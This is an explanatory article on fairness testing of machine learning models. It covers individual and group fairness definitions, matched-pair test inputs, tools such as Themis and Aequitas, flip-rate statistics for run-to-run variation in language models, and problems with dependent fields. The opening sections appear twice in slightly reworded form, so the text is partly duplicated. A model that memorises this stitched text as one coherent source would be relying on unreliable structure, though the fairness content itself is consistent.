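# Matched pairs and demographically diverse sets as test inputs for fairness testing of machine learning models

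## Individual fairness, group fairness and what counts as a test input

Fairness testing means running a machine learning model on chosen inputs to check whether its outputs depend on a sensitive attribute, a characteristic such as sex, race or age that should not affect the model's decision. Banks, employers and courts use such models to score people. Psychometricians began investigating the fairness of educational tests in the late 1960s, according to *Fairness Testing* (2022), a survey of the field by Chen, Zhang and colleagues. Researchers in machine learning and software engineering began studying fairness around 2008, and 89% of the publications on fairness testing date from 2019 or later.

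Most definitions of fairness belong to one of two families. Individual fairness requires that similar people get similar outputs. Group fairness compares outcomes across populations, for instance the share of men and the share of women whose applications succeed. The choice of family determines which inputs a tester needs.

### The loan model

Suppose a bank uses a model to decide on loan applications. For each applicant, the model receives an income, a savings balance and a race, and it outputs either approve or refuse. Race has two invented values, green and purple. Approval is the favourable outcome, meaning the output an applicant would want. This example is simplified from one in *Fairness Testing* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017), which introduced an early testing tool called Themis.

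In the definitions, X stands for an applicant's income and savings, and A for race. Ŷ is the model's decision, 1 for approve and 0 for refuse. Y is the true outcome, 1 if the applicant would repay the loan and 0 if they would default. Y is not an input to the model, and the bank learns it only for people who receive a loan.

### Test inputs and test oracles

*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) lists the four parts of an ordinary software test as the input, the program, the output and the test oracle, which is the rule that decides whether the output is correct. Its running example is a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. A tester gives it the input 1900. The right answer is "no", because 1900 is divisible by 100 but not by 400, so if the function returns "yes", the tester has found a bug with a single input.

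A tester who knows the right answer can check a program's output directly. For many programs nobody knows the right answer, or working it out by hand takes too much work, and software engineers call this the oracle problem. One way around it is to use a metamorphic relation, a known relationship between the outputs of two runs. A tester may not know the sine of 0.7 but knows that it equals the sine of π − 0.7, so a program that returns different values for the two has a bug. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines an oracle as a function that accepts or rejects a whole sequence of inputs and observed responses. The sequence may contain several runs, so the definition covers metamorphic relations.

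Suppose the loan model refuses a purple applicant with an income of 40,000 and savings of 5,000. This single run can't show whether the refusal is a fairness failure, because the model may refuse everyone with those finances. Even if the tester knew that the applicant would have repaid, that would show only that the model made a mistake, and a model can make mistakes about applicants of any race. To learn whether race made a difference, the tester has to know what the model does with green applicants, which takes at least one more run.

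In research on program verification, Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness as a Program Property*, classify individual fairness as a hyperproperty, a property of several runs of a program taken together. *CertiFair* (2022), a method for certifying neural networks, therefore joins two copies of the network into one larger network that accepts a pair of inputs. Standard verification techniques can then search for a pair that breaks the fairness condition.

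### Individual fairness

The best-known definition comes from Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*. Their principle is that any two people who are similar with respect to a task should receive similar treatment. To make it exact they need two measures of distance. The first, d(x, x′), measures how far apart two people x and x′ are for the purpose of the task. The second, D, measures how far apart the model's treatment of them is. They allow the model to decide partly at random, so M(x) is the set of probabilities that the model gives to each outcome for person x. The model is fair if, for every two people,

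D(M(x), M(x′)) ≤ d(x, x′).

Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. Dwork and colleagues consider two choices of D, one of which is statistical distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the outcome probabilities. If the loan model approves one applicant with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.6, the statistical distance between their treatments is 0.3. This satisfies the condition if the distance between the applicants themselves is 0.5 but violates it if that distance is 0.1.

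The randomness matters because a model that always gives the same person the same yes-or-no answer treats any two people either identically (D = 0) or completely differently (D = 1). To meet the condition above, it would have to give the same answer to any two people at a distance below 1, which leaves few places to put a decision boundary.

The definition depends on a distance d that it does not supply. Dwork and colleagues imagine that a regulator might impose the distance or a civil rights organisation might propose it, and that it would be public and open to revision. They concede that justifying the assumption that such a distance is available is among the hardest parts of their framework. To test the loan model against this definition, somebody would first have to decide how many units of savings make up for a missing unit of income.

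Most software testers avoid the difficulty by using a narrower rule: changing only the sensitive attribute must not change the output. If f(X, A) is the model's decision, the rule for the loan model is

f(X, green) = f(X, purple) for every combination X of income and savings.

Galhotra and colleagues formulated this rule for testing, and Chen and colleagues list it as causal fairness. Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, treat it as a special case of the distance-based definition. If d depends only on income and savings, a green and a purple applicant with identical finances are at distance zero, so the model must treat them identically. The tester no longer has to say how similar two different applicants are, because the rule only compares an applicant with a copy. Unlike the distance-based definition, however,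 it does not compare applicants whose finances are close but not equal. It also holds income and savings fixed when race changes, whereas counterfactual fairness, a stricter related definition, would change whatever features race affects.

A matched pair is two inputs that differ in the sensitive attribute and are otherwise the same, or as comparable as the test can make them. If the two inputs get different outputs, the pair is a flip. Papers on testing usually count the inputs in flips and call them individual discriminatory instances.

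### Group fairness

Group definitions ignore who resembles whom and compare rates. Three of them recur throughout the testing literature.

Statistical parity, also known as demographic parity, requires the same rate of favourable outcomes in each group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = green) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = purple).

The loan model satisfies it if it approves the same share of green applicants as of purple applicants.

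The other two come from Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, and both take the true outcome into account. Equal opportunity requires

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = green, Y = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = purple, Y = 1).

For the loan model, people who would repay must have the same chance of approval whatever their race. Equalized odds is stricter and requires

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = green, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = purple, Y = y) for y = 0 and for y = 1.

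People who would default must then also have equal chances of being mistakenly approved. Unequal error rates caused the controversy over risk scores in American courts. Galhotra and colleagues cite the finding that the software wrongly labelled black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants.

A model can meet one of the three definitions and fail another. In the invented figures below, 60 of 100 green applicants and 40 of 100 purple applicants would repay. The two versions of the loan model make the same decisions about green applicants and differ only in how many purple defaulters they approve.

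| | Green, both versions | Purple, version 1 | Purple, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved among those who would repay | 48 of 60 (80%) | 32 of 40 (80%) | 32 of 40 (80%) |
| Approved among those who would default | 8 of 40 (20%) | 12 of 60 (20%) | 24 of 60 (40%) |
| Approved overall | 56 of 100 | 44 of 100 | 56 of 100 |

Both versions satisfy equal opportunity. Version 1 also satisfies equalized odds but misses statistical parity by 12 percentage points. Version 2 achieves statistical parity, but only by lending to twelve more purple applicants who will default, which violates equalized odds.

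Hardt and colleagues object that a bank can satisfy statistical parity by approving qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other, as long as the approval percentages match. They also object that a perfect model, which approves exactly the people who would repay, can fail it, as it would by 20 points in this example. I don't think this makes statistical parity useless, because it is the only one of the three criteria that a tester can check without knowing who would repay.

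## Individual fairness, group fairness and what counts as a test input

Fairness testing means running a machine learning model on chosen inputs to check whether its outputs depend on a sensitive attribute, which is a characteristic such as sex, race or age that should not affect the model's decision. Banks, employers and courts use machine learning models to score people. According to *Fairness Testing*, a survey by Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), psychometricians began investigating the fairness of educational tests in the late 1960s. Researchers in machine learning and software engineering joined in around 2008, and 89% of the publications on fairness testing date from 2019 or later.

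Most definitions of fairness concern either individuals or groups. Individual fairness means that similar people should get similar outputs. Group fairness compares outcomes across populations, for instance the share of men and the share of women whose applications succeed. The type of fairness being tested determines which inputs the tester needs.

### The loan model

Suppose a bank uses a model to decide on loan applications. The model receives each applicant's income, savings balance and race, and returns either approve or refuse. Race has two invented values, green and purple. Approval is the favourable outcome, meaning the output an applicant would want. This example is simplified from one in *Fairness Testing* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017), which introduced an early testing tool called Themis.

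In the definitions, X stands for an applicant's income and savings, and A for race. Ŷ is the model's decision, 1 for approve and 0 for refuse. Y is the true outcome, 1 if the applicant would repay the loan and 0 if they would default. Y is never an input to the model, and the bank learns it only for people who receive a loan.

### Test inputs and test oracles

*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) divides an ordinary software test into the input, the program, the output and the test oracle, which is the rule that decides whether the output is correct. Its running example is a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. The year 1900 was not a leap year, because 1900 is divisible by 100 but not by 400. If the function returns "yes" for 1900, that single input is enough to show that it has a bug.

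Checking a program's output against the right answer requires somebody to know that answer. For many programs nobody does, or working it out by hand takes too much effort. Software engineers call this the oracle problem. One way around it is to check a metamorphic relation, a known relationship between the outputs of two runs. For example, a tester may not know the sine of 0.7 but does know that it equals the sine of π − 0.7, so a program that returns clearly different values for the two has a bug. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines an oracle broadly enough to allow this, as a function that accepts or rejects a whole sequence of inputs and observed responses, which may contain several runs.

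Suppose the loan model refuses a purple applicant with an income of 40,000 and savings of 5,000. The tester can't tell from this single run whether the refusal is a fairness failure, because the model may refuse everyone with those finances. Even if the tester knew that this applicant would have repaid, the refusal would only be a mistake, and a model can make mistakes about applicants of any race. To learn whether race made a difference, the tester has to run the model at least once more, on a green applicant.

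In program verification, *Fairness as a Program Property* (Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2016) classifies individual fairness as a hyperproperty, a property of several runs of a program taken together. *CertiFair* (2022), a method for certifying neural networks, therefore joins two copies of the network into one that accepts a pair of inputs. Standard verification techniques can then search for a pair that breaks the fairness condition.

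### Individual fairness

The best-known definition comes from *Fairness Through Awareness*, by Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011). Their principle is that any two people who are similar with respect to a task should receive similar treatment. To make it exact they need two measures of distance. The first, d(x, x′), measures how far apart two people x and x′ are for the purpose of the task. The second, D, measures how far apart the model's treatment of them is. They allow the model to decide partly at random, so M(x) is the set of probabilities that the model gives to each outcome for person x. The model is fair if, for every two people,

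D(M(x), M(x′)) ≤ d(x, x′).

Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. Statistical distance, one of the two choices of D that Dwork and colleagues consider, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities of each outcome. If the loan model approves one applicant with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.6, the statistical distance between their treatments is 0.3. This satisfies the condition if the applicants are at distance 0.5 from each other, but violates it if they are at distance 0.1.

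The randomness matters because a model that always gives the same person the same yes-or-no answer treats any two people either identically (D = 0) or completely differently (D = 1). Under the condition above, it would have to give the same answer to any two people at a distance below 1, which leaves it little room to give different people different answers.

The definition depends on a distance, d, but does not specify it. Dwork and colleagues imagine that a regulator might impose the distance or a civil rights organisation might propose it, and that it would be public and open to revision. They concede that justifying access to such a distance is among the hardest parts of their framework. Before anyone could test the loan model against the definition, somebody would have to decide how much extra savings makes up for a lower income.

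Most software testers avoid the difficulty by using a narrower rule: changing only the sensitive attribute must not change the output. If f(X, A) is the model's decision, the rule for the loan model is

f(X, green) = f(X, purple) for every combination X of income and savings.

Galhotra and colleagues built Themis around this rule, and Chen and colleagues list it as causal fairness. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a special case of the distance-based definition. If d depends only on income and savings, a green and a purple applicant with identical finances are at distance zero, so the condition requires the model to treat them identically. The tester doesn't have to specify how similar two different applicants are, because the rule only compares an applicant with an altered copy. However, the rule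 doesn't cover applicants whose finances are close but not equal. It also holds income and savings fixed when race changes, whereas a related definition, counterfactual fairness, would change any features that race affects.

A matched pair is two inputs that differ in the sensitive attribute and are otherwise the same, or as comparable as the test can make them. If the model gives the two inputs different outputs, the pair is a flip. Papers on testing usually count the inputs in flips and call them individual discriminatory instances.

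### Group fairness

Group definitions ignore who resembles whom and compare rates. Three of them recur throughout the testing literature.

Statistical parity, also known as demographic parity, requires the same rate of favourable outcomes in each group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = green) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = purple).

The loan model satisfies statistical parity when it approves the same share of green and purple applicants. The Lipschitz condition guarantees this only when the two groups are close together under the metric d.

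Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed the other two in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, and both take the true outcome into account. Equal opportunity requires

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = green, Y = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = purple, Y = 1).

For the loan model, people who would repay must have the same chance of approval whatever their race. Equalized odds is stricter:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = green, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = purple, Y = y) for y = 0 and for y = 1.

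People who would default must then also have the same chance of mistaken approval in every group. Real disputes have been about error rates like these. Galhotra and colleagues cite the finding that risk-scoring software in American courts wrongly labelled black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants.

The three definitions can disagree about the same model. In this invented example, 60 of 100 green applicants and 40 of 100 purple applicants would repay. The figures below compare two versions of the loan model that differ only in how many purple defaulters they approve.

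| | Green, both versions | Purple, version 1 | Purple, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approvals among those who would repay | 48 of 60 (80%) | 32 of 40 (80%) | 32 of 40 (80%) |
| Approvals among those who would default | 8 of 40 (20%) | 12 of 60 (20%) | 24 of 60 (40%) |
| All approvals | 56 of 100 | 44 of 100 | 56 of 100 |

Version 1 satisfies equal opportunity and equalized odds but misses statistical parity by 12 percentage points. Version 2 achieves statistical parity only by lending to twelve more purple applicants who will default, which violates equalized odds but not equal opportunity.

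Hardt and colleagues object to statistical parity for two reasons. A bank can satisfy it by approving qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other, as long as it approves the same percentage of each group. Yet a perfect model, which approved exactly the people who would repay, would fail it by 20 points in this example. Statistical parity still has a large practical advantage, because a tester can check it without knowing who would repay.

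### The input that each definition requires

The individual definitions compare two people, so the smallest possible test is a pair. For the narrow rule, the tester does not need records of real people and can write any application, copy it, change green to purple and run both. The rule is a metamorphic relation, and Galhotra and colleagues point out that the equality of the two outputs is itself the oracle. The tester therefore does not need to know whether either applicant deserved the loan. A test of the distance-based definition also takes a pair, plus an agreed value of d for that pair.

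Under the strict form of the rule, a single flip is enough to show that a model violates it. *Fairify* (2022), another verification method for neural networks, therefore treats individual fairness as a worst-case property and group fairness as an average-case one. Albarghouthi and colleagues use a looser form, which requires the probability that similar inputs get different outputs to be below some small tolerance, so a single flip no longer proves a violation.

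Group definitions compare rates, and estimating a rate takes many inputs, so the tester needs a diverse set, one with enough members of each group to compare them. The green applicants in it don't have to resemble the purple ones. To test for statistical parity, the tester has to know each applicant's race and the model's decision. Equal opportunity also requires people in each group who are known to repay, and equalized odds requires known defaulters as well. Hardt and colleagues call such criteria oblivious because they depend only on the joint distribution of decision, group and true outcome. If each of these has two values, the distribution consists of eight numbers, one per combination. Once the model has made its decisions, the calculation doesn't use income or savings.

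No single member of a diverse set can reveal a violation. In the figures above, reversing the decision on one purple applicant moves the purple approval rate by one point. The oracle is also less clear-cut than for a pair. Requiring exactly equal rates would be too strict, so testers set a threshold for the group gap, the difference between the two groups' rates. Chen and colleagues report that choosing this threshold is hard. The result also depends on where the set comes from. Albarghouthi and colleagues note that a mortgage program may be fair for one pool of applicants and unfair for another, whereas a flip in a matched pair does not depend on who else applies.

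*How Fair is Software Fairness Testing?* (Barcomb, Licorish and colleagues, 2026) raises a more basic objection to both individual and group fairness. It argues that neither takes account of systemic bias, so evaluations put equality ahead of equity. The objection seems strongest against the narrow individual rule. If past discrimination has left purple applicants with smaller savings, a pair with equal savings cannot reveal this effect. Statistical parity is less vulnerable to the objection because it compares approval rates regardless of savings.

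### What researchers have tested

Chen and colleagues found 100 papers on fairness testing by screening 7,674 results from 48 keyword searches of a publication database, following citations and writing to authors. Of these papers, 46 study group fairness, 46 study individual fairness and 8 study both.

The balance does not hold among techniques for generating test inputs, nearly all of which target individual fairness. Most of these use the narrow rule. TestSGD is one of the few techniques that target group fairness. It looks for gaps in favourable outcomes between subgroups, which combine two or more sensitive attributes, such as women over 40.

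The survey's explanation is that real data supplies diverse sets but rarely matched pairs. A bank's file of past applicants will normally contain plenty of green people and plenty of purple people, so a researcher studying group fairness can start from that file. But it may well contain no two people of different races with identical income and savings, and a match is even less likely in real applications, which have many more fields. A researcher who wants pairs therefore has to make them. This explanation is an interpretation that the survey did not measure, but it fits the definitions well.

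The wider literature has no such balance between individual and group fairness. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) found that group metrics dominate research on software fairness and that no single individual metric stands out. Benítez-Peña and colleagues attribute the rarity of individual fairness in applied work to the difficulty of specifying a similarity measure. Testers who adopt the narrow rule do not face that difficulty, which probably helps to explain why individual fairness is so much more common in testing than elsewhere.

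Recent test generators still use matched pairs. *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* (2025) describes the usual procedure as pairing two samples that differ only in the sensitive feature, then randomly changing the other features of both to find as many distinct discriminatory instances as possible.

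## How a matched pair is built, run and scored

To run a pair test on the loan model, a tester might submit an application with an income of 40,000 and savings of 15,000 once as green and once as purple, then check whether the two decisions match. The tester doesn't need to know the right decision, because the test only compares the two outputs with each other. But if the decisions differ, the test can't show whether the bank should approve both applicants or refuse both. Matching decisions may also both be wrong, since a model that refuses everybody would pass every pair test.

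### Themis

Galhotra and colleagues automated this procedure in Themis, which chooses inputs at random. Most later tools kept the pairs but replaced the random choice with a guided search. Themis has to run the model but does not need access to its code. The user supplies the input fields and their possible values, the sensitive attributes to test, a confidence level and an acceptable margin of error. Themis only handles fields with a fixed set of values, so the user first has to divide a quantity such as income into brackets.

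The result is the causal discrimination score. If K is the set of all possible inputs and S(k) is the model's output for input k, the score is the fraction of inputs k in K for which

some k′ in K differs from k only in the chosen sensitive attributes, and S(k′) ≠ S(k).

Angell, Johnson and colleagues (2018), describing version 2.0 of the tool in *Themis*, define the score slightly differently. They group all versions of an application that differ only in the sensitive attributes into one class, and the score is the share of classes in which at least two versions get different outputs. The two definitions give the same number when K contains every combination of values, because the classes are then all the same size.

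Running every possible input would take too long for any realistic model, so Themis estimates the score from a sample:

1. Draw an input at random from all the combinations that the fields allow, and run the model on it.
2. Run the model on the other versions of that input, stopping as soon as one gets a different output. If one does, add 1 to the count.
3. After a minimum number of draws, divide the count by the number of draws r to get p, the estimated score.
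4. Stop if the margin of error is below the user's limit. Otherwise draw another input, up to a fixed maximum.

The margin of error is

z × √(p(1 − p)/r),

where z depends on the confidence level and is 1.96 for 95%. This is the usual formula for a proportion, but it works badly when flips are rare. If no draw has produced a flip, p is 0 and the margin of error is also 0, however few draws there have been. Suppose the minimum is 100 draws and one input in 1,000 flips. There is a 90% chance that 100 random draws miss every flip, in which case Themis stops and reports a score of exactly 0.

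Angell and colleagues demonstrate Themis on a loan program short enough to check by hand. The program approves green and orange applicants only if they earn more than $50,000. It approves applicants of other races only if they earn at most $50,000 or more than $100,000. Race therefore changes the decision in two of the three income brackets, and the exact score is 66.7%, which Themis estimated at 66.9%. Themis also lists the pairs behind the score, such as an orange man in the middle bracket who gets a loan and an otherwise identical blue man who doesn't. A developer can follow both runs through the code to find where they diverge.

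For their main evaluation, Galhotra and colleagues trained eight decision systems on two public datasets, producing 20 trained instances. The systems trained on census records for about 45,000 people predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, and those trained on credit records for 1,000 people predict whether someone's credit is good or bad. Four systems are standard machine learning algorithms, which the researchers trained once on each dataset. The other four come from research on avoiding discrimination. The researchers trained each of these twice on the census data, once to avoid gender discrimination and once to avoid race discrimination, and once on the credit data to avoid gender discrimination. Causal discrimination scores for race and gender ranged from below 0.01% to 38.4%. The gender scores on the credit data are harder to interpret because that dataset merges gender and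 marital status into one field.

### Ten loan applications by hand

In this invented run, the tester draws ten applications at random and submits each one twice. Amounts are in thousands.

| Application | Income | Savings | Decision as green | Decision as purple | Flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 3 | refuse | refuse | no |
| 2 | 58 | 10 | approve | approve | no |
| 3 | 40 | 15 | approve | refuse | yes |
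| 4 | 46 | 2 | refuse | approve | yes |
| 5 | 31 | 6 | refuse | refuse | no |
| 6 | 75 | 1 | approve | approve | no |
| 7 | 38 | 20 | approve | refuse | yes |
| 8 | 27 | 12 | refuse | refuse | no |
| 9 | 52 | 8 | approve | approve | no |
| 10 | 44 | 4 | refuse | refuse | no |

Three of the ten pairs flip, so the estimated score is 30%. In a paper that counts individual discriminatory instances, the total would be six, because each flipped pair contains two inputs. The margin of error at 95% confidence is 1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7/10), or 28 percentage points, so ten applications give only a very rough estimate of the true score. If the estimate stayed at 30%, Themis would need 323 draws to bring the margin below 5 points.

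The score does not show who benefits, but the individual pairs do. Applications 3 and 7 do better as green, while application 4 does better as purple. Applications 3 and 7 both have large savings, which suggests that the model gives purple applicants less credit for savings. This is correct, because the model approves green applicants when income plus savings is at least 50, and purple applicants when income alone is at least 45.

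### More than two values, or several attributes

With four races instead of two, every application has three alternative versions, and Themis tries them until one gets a different decision. *Automated Directed Fairness Testing* (Udeshi, Arora and Chattopadhyay, 2018) introduced Aequitas, a tool that generates every combination of sensitive values for each input it draws. Udeshi and colleagues consider this practical because a model usually has few sensitive fields.

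When an attribute has more than two values, the flip rate can be calculated over pairs or over applications. Suppose a model approves the green and orange versions of an application but refuses the blue one. Two of the three possible pairs flip, so the rate over pairs is two thirds. The causal discrimination score counts the whole application as a flip, which gives 100%. Each additional value also gives an application another chance to flip, so a score for an attribute with ten values isn't directly comparable with a score for an attribute with two.

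A tester can also change several attributes at once. *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025) allows any pair in which at least one sensitive attribute differs and all other features are equal. If the loan model also received an age bracket, under 40 or over 40, each application would have four versions. If the model approves the green applicant under 40 and refuses the purple applicant over 40, the cause might be race, age or their combination, and the tester has to check the other two versions to find out.

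A yes-or-no verdict on each application also does not show how much its versions differ. Akash, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters*, propose counting the distinct outcomes instead. They run all K versions of an input, group outputs that are close together, and call the model k-discriminant if k groups result. An ordinary flip has k = 2. On one network trained on census data, with 90 versions of each input, their search found an average of 2,245 inputs that violated individual fairness, of which about four reached the maximum of 19 groups. A developer with thousands of flips to investigate could start with those four. But the count depends on how the outputs are grouped. If a tester divides the range from 0 to 1 into equal intervals, scores of 0.199 and 0.201 can fall into different groups.

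### Scores and text

Many models output a number, such as an estimated probability of repayment, and two versions of an application will rarely get exactly the same one. Udeshi and colleagues therefore count a pair as a flip only if

|f(I) − f(I′)| > γ,

where I and I′ are the two inputs, f is the model's output and γ is a threshold that the user chooses. If the loan model gives the green version a score of 0.62 and the purple version 0.58, the pair flips at a threshold of 0.03 but not at 0.05. Galhotra and colleagues allow for any output, including a ranked list of hotels, by asking for a function that maps two outputs to a distance between 0 and 1. They say that choosing it takes expertise in the domain.

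A threshold discards every difference below it. If purple versions always scored 0.04 lower, a test with a threshold of 0.05 would find no flips. Converting scores into decisions can also hide differences. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, give the example of a model whose probability of answering "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.85. The answer is still "yes", so the change does not count as a flip. They recommend measuring the distance between the two sets of output probabilities for each pair and averaging over pairs. They found that such measures detect effects far more reliably than flip rates.

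Chen and colleagues also describe the fairness degree, the largest difference in predictions within any pair. It needs no threshold, but *Error Parity Fairness* (2022) argues that a few rare, extreme cases can determine it. The maximum is useful for finding the worst treatment any applicant could receive, while an average better describes how the model usually behaves.

Text is harder to compare because a language model asked to write two rejection letters will word them differently even if it treats both applicants alike. A test that required identical text would fail almost every pair. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) instead requires similar behaviour on whatever matters for the task. Chen and colleagues list features that testers have compared, including sentiment, politeness and toxicity. A sentence about a woman should not have the same translation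 as a sentence about a man, so testers of machine translation systems ignore the words they changed and compare the rest.

*Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Parziale, Catolino and colleagues, 2025) presents CAFFE, a framework that measures how similar two responses are in meaning. Each test case states the purpose of the prompt, the conversation around it and the expected fairness threshold. Writing the threshold into the test case makes it harder to choose one afterwards that gives a convenient result. But a general measure of similarity may rate a letter approving a loan and a letter refusing it as close, because they share a topic, a tone and most of their words. If the text contains a decision, it seems safer to extract the decision and compare that.

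### Models that vary from run to run

Language models choose their words partly at random, so unlike the loan model, they often give different answers to the same input. A pair may therefore flip for reasons unrelated to the sensitive attribute. *Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured how often decisions change when the input stays the same. A model made a series of decisions about 16 invented patients, including whether to admit them and whether to prescribe opioids, and the exercise was repeated ten times without changing anything. The model's decisions differed in 8.7% of comparisons between two runs. The rate was 2.2% for escalation to intensive care and 17.9% for caution about controlled substances, for which the model had received no criteria. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

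Bellibatlu and colleagues call this rate the instability floor. Suppose a language model approves the green version of an application with probability p and the purple version with probability q. Two runs of the green version disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and two runs of the purple version with probability 2q(1 − q). One run of each version gives a flip with probability

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = ½[2p(1 − p) + 2q(1 − q)] + (p − q)².

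So the expected flip rate is the average of the two floors plus the square of the real difference. If p is 0.6 and q is 0.5, the average floor is 0.49 and the flip rate is 0.50. A ten-point disadvantage for purple applicants therefore adds only one point to the flip rate. This is why Bellibatlu and colleagues warn that a flip rate no higher than the floor is not evidence of fairness.

*Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) reports both rates for models that assess the work of call-centre staff. Claude 4 Sonnet had a flip rate of 5.41%, against 1.33% for unchanged inputs, and DeepSeek-R1 had 10.88%, against 9.00%. If the assessments are yes-or-no and the baseline reflects both versions of each input, the formula implies that even DeepSeek-R1's excess of 1.88 points corresponds to a typical difference of about 14 points in the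 probability of a "yes", since 0.14 squared is roughly 0.02.

Counting flips in each direction is more sensitive to a consistent disadvantage. Randomness alone should produce about as many flips in favour of green as in favour of purple, so a clear imbalance points to an effect of race. One run per version is enough for this if the tester has many different applications, although effects that favour green in some cases and purple in others can cancel out. To learn whether race affects the decision on one application, the tester has to run each version many times and compare the approval rates.

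Another approach is to reduce the randomness. Most language models have a setting called temperature, and at zero the model always picks the most probable word. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that setting it to zero removed all disagreement between repeated runs in three of four models running on their own computer. A model they accessed over the internet still gave different answers to the same input in 22 of 960 comparisons. Taking the majority decision of five runs reduced the floor by 39% for their main model, but this tests a system that uses majority voting, which may not be the system in use. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) uses the same random seed, the number that fixes a model's random choices, for both members of each pair, and reports the floor alongside its estimates.

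Repeating a run does not show how the model reacts to edits in general. Yang and colleagues changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. When they reworded a sentence and left the gender the same, the model changed its answer to 14.1%.

### One flip, a count of flips and a flip rate

The weakest result of a pair test is that at least one flip exists. If the model always gives the same answer to the same input, one flip proves that the sensitive attribute can change a decision and gives the developer a concrete case to investigate. It doesn't show whether this happens to one applicant in a million or one in two.

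Many tools report a count of the discriminatory instances they find. Developers can use a large collection of flips to retrain a model, as Udeshi and colleagues did, but its size depends heavily on the tool and how long it runs. On the same census network, with 90 versions per input, the method of Akash and colleagues found 18.6 violations on average in its verification stage, while the older method Fairify found 0.6. Percentages can also mislead. Up to 70% of the inputs that Aequitas generated were discriminatory, but it deliberately searches near flips it has already found, so this figure measures how well the search worked, not the share of people the model would treat unfairly. *Wasserstein projection distance for fairness testing of regression models* (2025) notes that methods of this kind usually report that discriminatory instances exist, without measuring disparities between groups.

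A flip rate describes the model if the tester draws the inputs at random from a stated distribution. Themis draws from all possible combinations of values by default, and Aequitas has a separate mode that does the same. Many of these combinations may never occur among real applicants. Galhotra and colleagues therefore also define an apparent score, which covers only part of the input space, such as inputs typical of a bank's own customers. The user can supply these as a set of test cases or as an operational profile, which is the distribution of inputs the model receives in use. Themis then gives no confidence level, because the score's accuracy depends on how good the user's information about the customers is.

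The choice of distribution can greatly change the flip rate. The model in the ten-application example approves everyone who earns at least 50,000, whatever their race, so its flip rate would be zero at a bank whose customers all earn that much.

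## What else must change when the sensitive attribute changes

Many fairness tests use census records that list both a person's sex and a relationship, such as "husband" or "wife". If a tester copies a married man's record and changes only the sex, the copy describes a female husband. *FairLay-ML* (Yu, Carreon and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that predicted that a black male cleaner, listed as a husband and working 80 hours a week, earned more than $50,000. Changing his sex to female moved the prediction below $50,000, but also changing "husband" to "wife" moved it back above $50,000. The first change in the prediction was a false alarm, because it depended on a combination of values that real records hardly ever contain.

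Changing only the sensitive attribute can also hide a real flip. Suppose a model ignores the sex field but gives husbands a higher score than wives. Changing only the sex has no effect, so the pair passes, although a woman in the same position would be listed as a wife and get the lower score. Here "husband" is a proxy for being male, meaning another feature correlated with the sensitive attribute. Postcodes are often proxies for race.

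A pair is a valid comparison if the second input describes somebody who could exist and who is the right counterpart to the person in the first. People can usually agree on who could exist, but researchers disagree about who counts as the right counterpart, which depends on what the tester wants to find out.

### FairLay-ML's check of 100 test cases

Yu and colleagues measured how often changing only the sex gives the wrong verdict. Their tool, FairLay-ML, generated 8,000 test cases for a model trained on the census data, using a method similar to that of Themis. They drew 100 of these at random, adjusted related fields by hand where a pair looked unnatural, and compared the verdicts. They report a false positive rate of 20.4% and a false negative rate of 27.5%. Those percentages fit only one division of 100 cases:

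| | Flip after adjustment | No flip after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Flip when only the sex changed | 37 | 10 |
| No flip when only the sex changed | 14 | 39 |

Changing only the sex therefore produced a false flip in 10 of the 49 pairs without a real one and missed 14 of the 51 real flips, so it misclassified almost a quarter of the pairs. The flip rate changed little, from 47% before adjustment to 51% after, because the two kinds of error nearly cancelled out. But a developer who retrained the model on the 47 original flips would have included ten false ones.

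Each error rate is based on about 50 pairs, so the margins of error at 95% confidence are 11 and 12 percentage points. The check also covers only one dataset and one attribute, and the relationship field in that dataset shows the sex of every husband and wife. Errors may well be rarer in data without such a field.

The rates also depend on the researchers' own adjustments being correct, and a small survey by Yu and colleagues suggests that other people would have made different ones. They asked 17 students to change the sex in a man's record to female, and other features as needed, up to seven in total, until the model withdrew the favourable outcome. Nine succeeded, with two to seven changes. Fellow students assessed these nine records 12 times in total. In all 12 assessments they accepted that the woman could exist, but in six they said she was too different from the original man, for instance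 because her education had changed. Some students thought that a separated person could still be listed as a husband or wife. Because the students were trying to change the model's decision, they had a reason to change more than necessary, so the survey probably overstates how much careful testers would disagree.

### Rules for dependent fields

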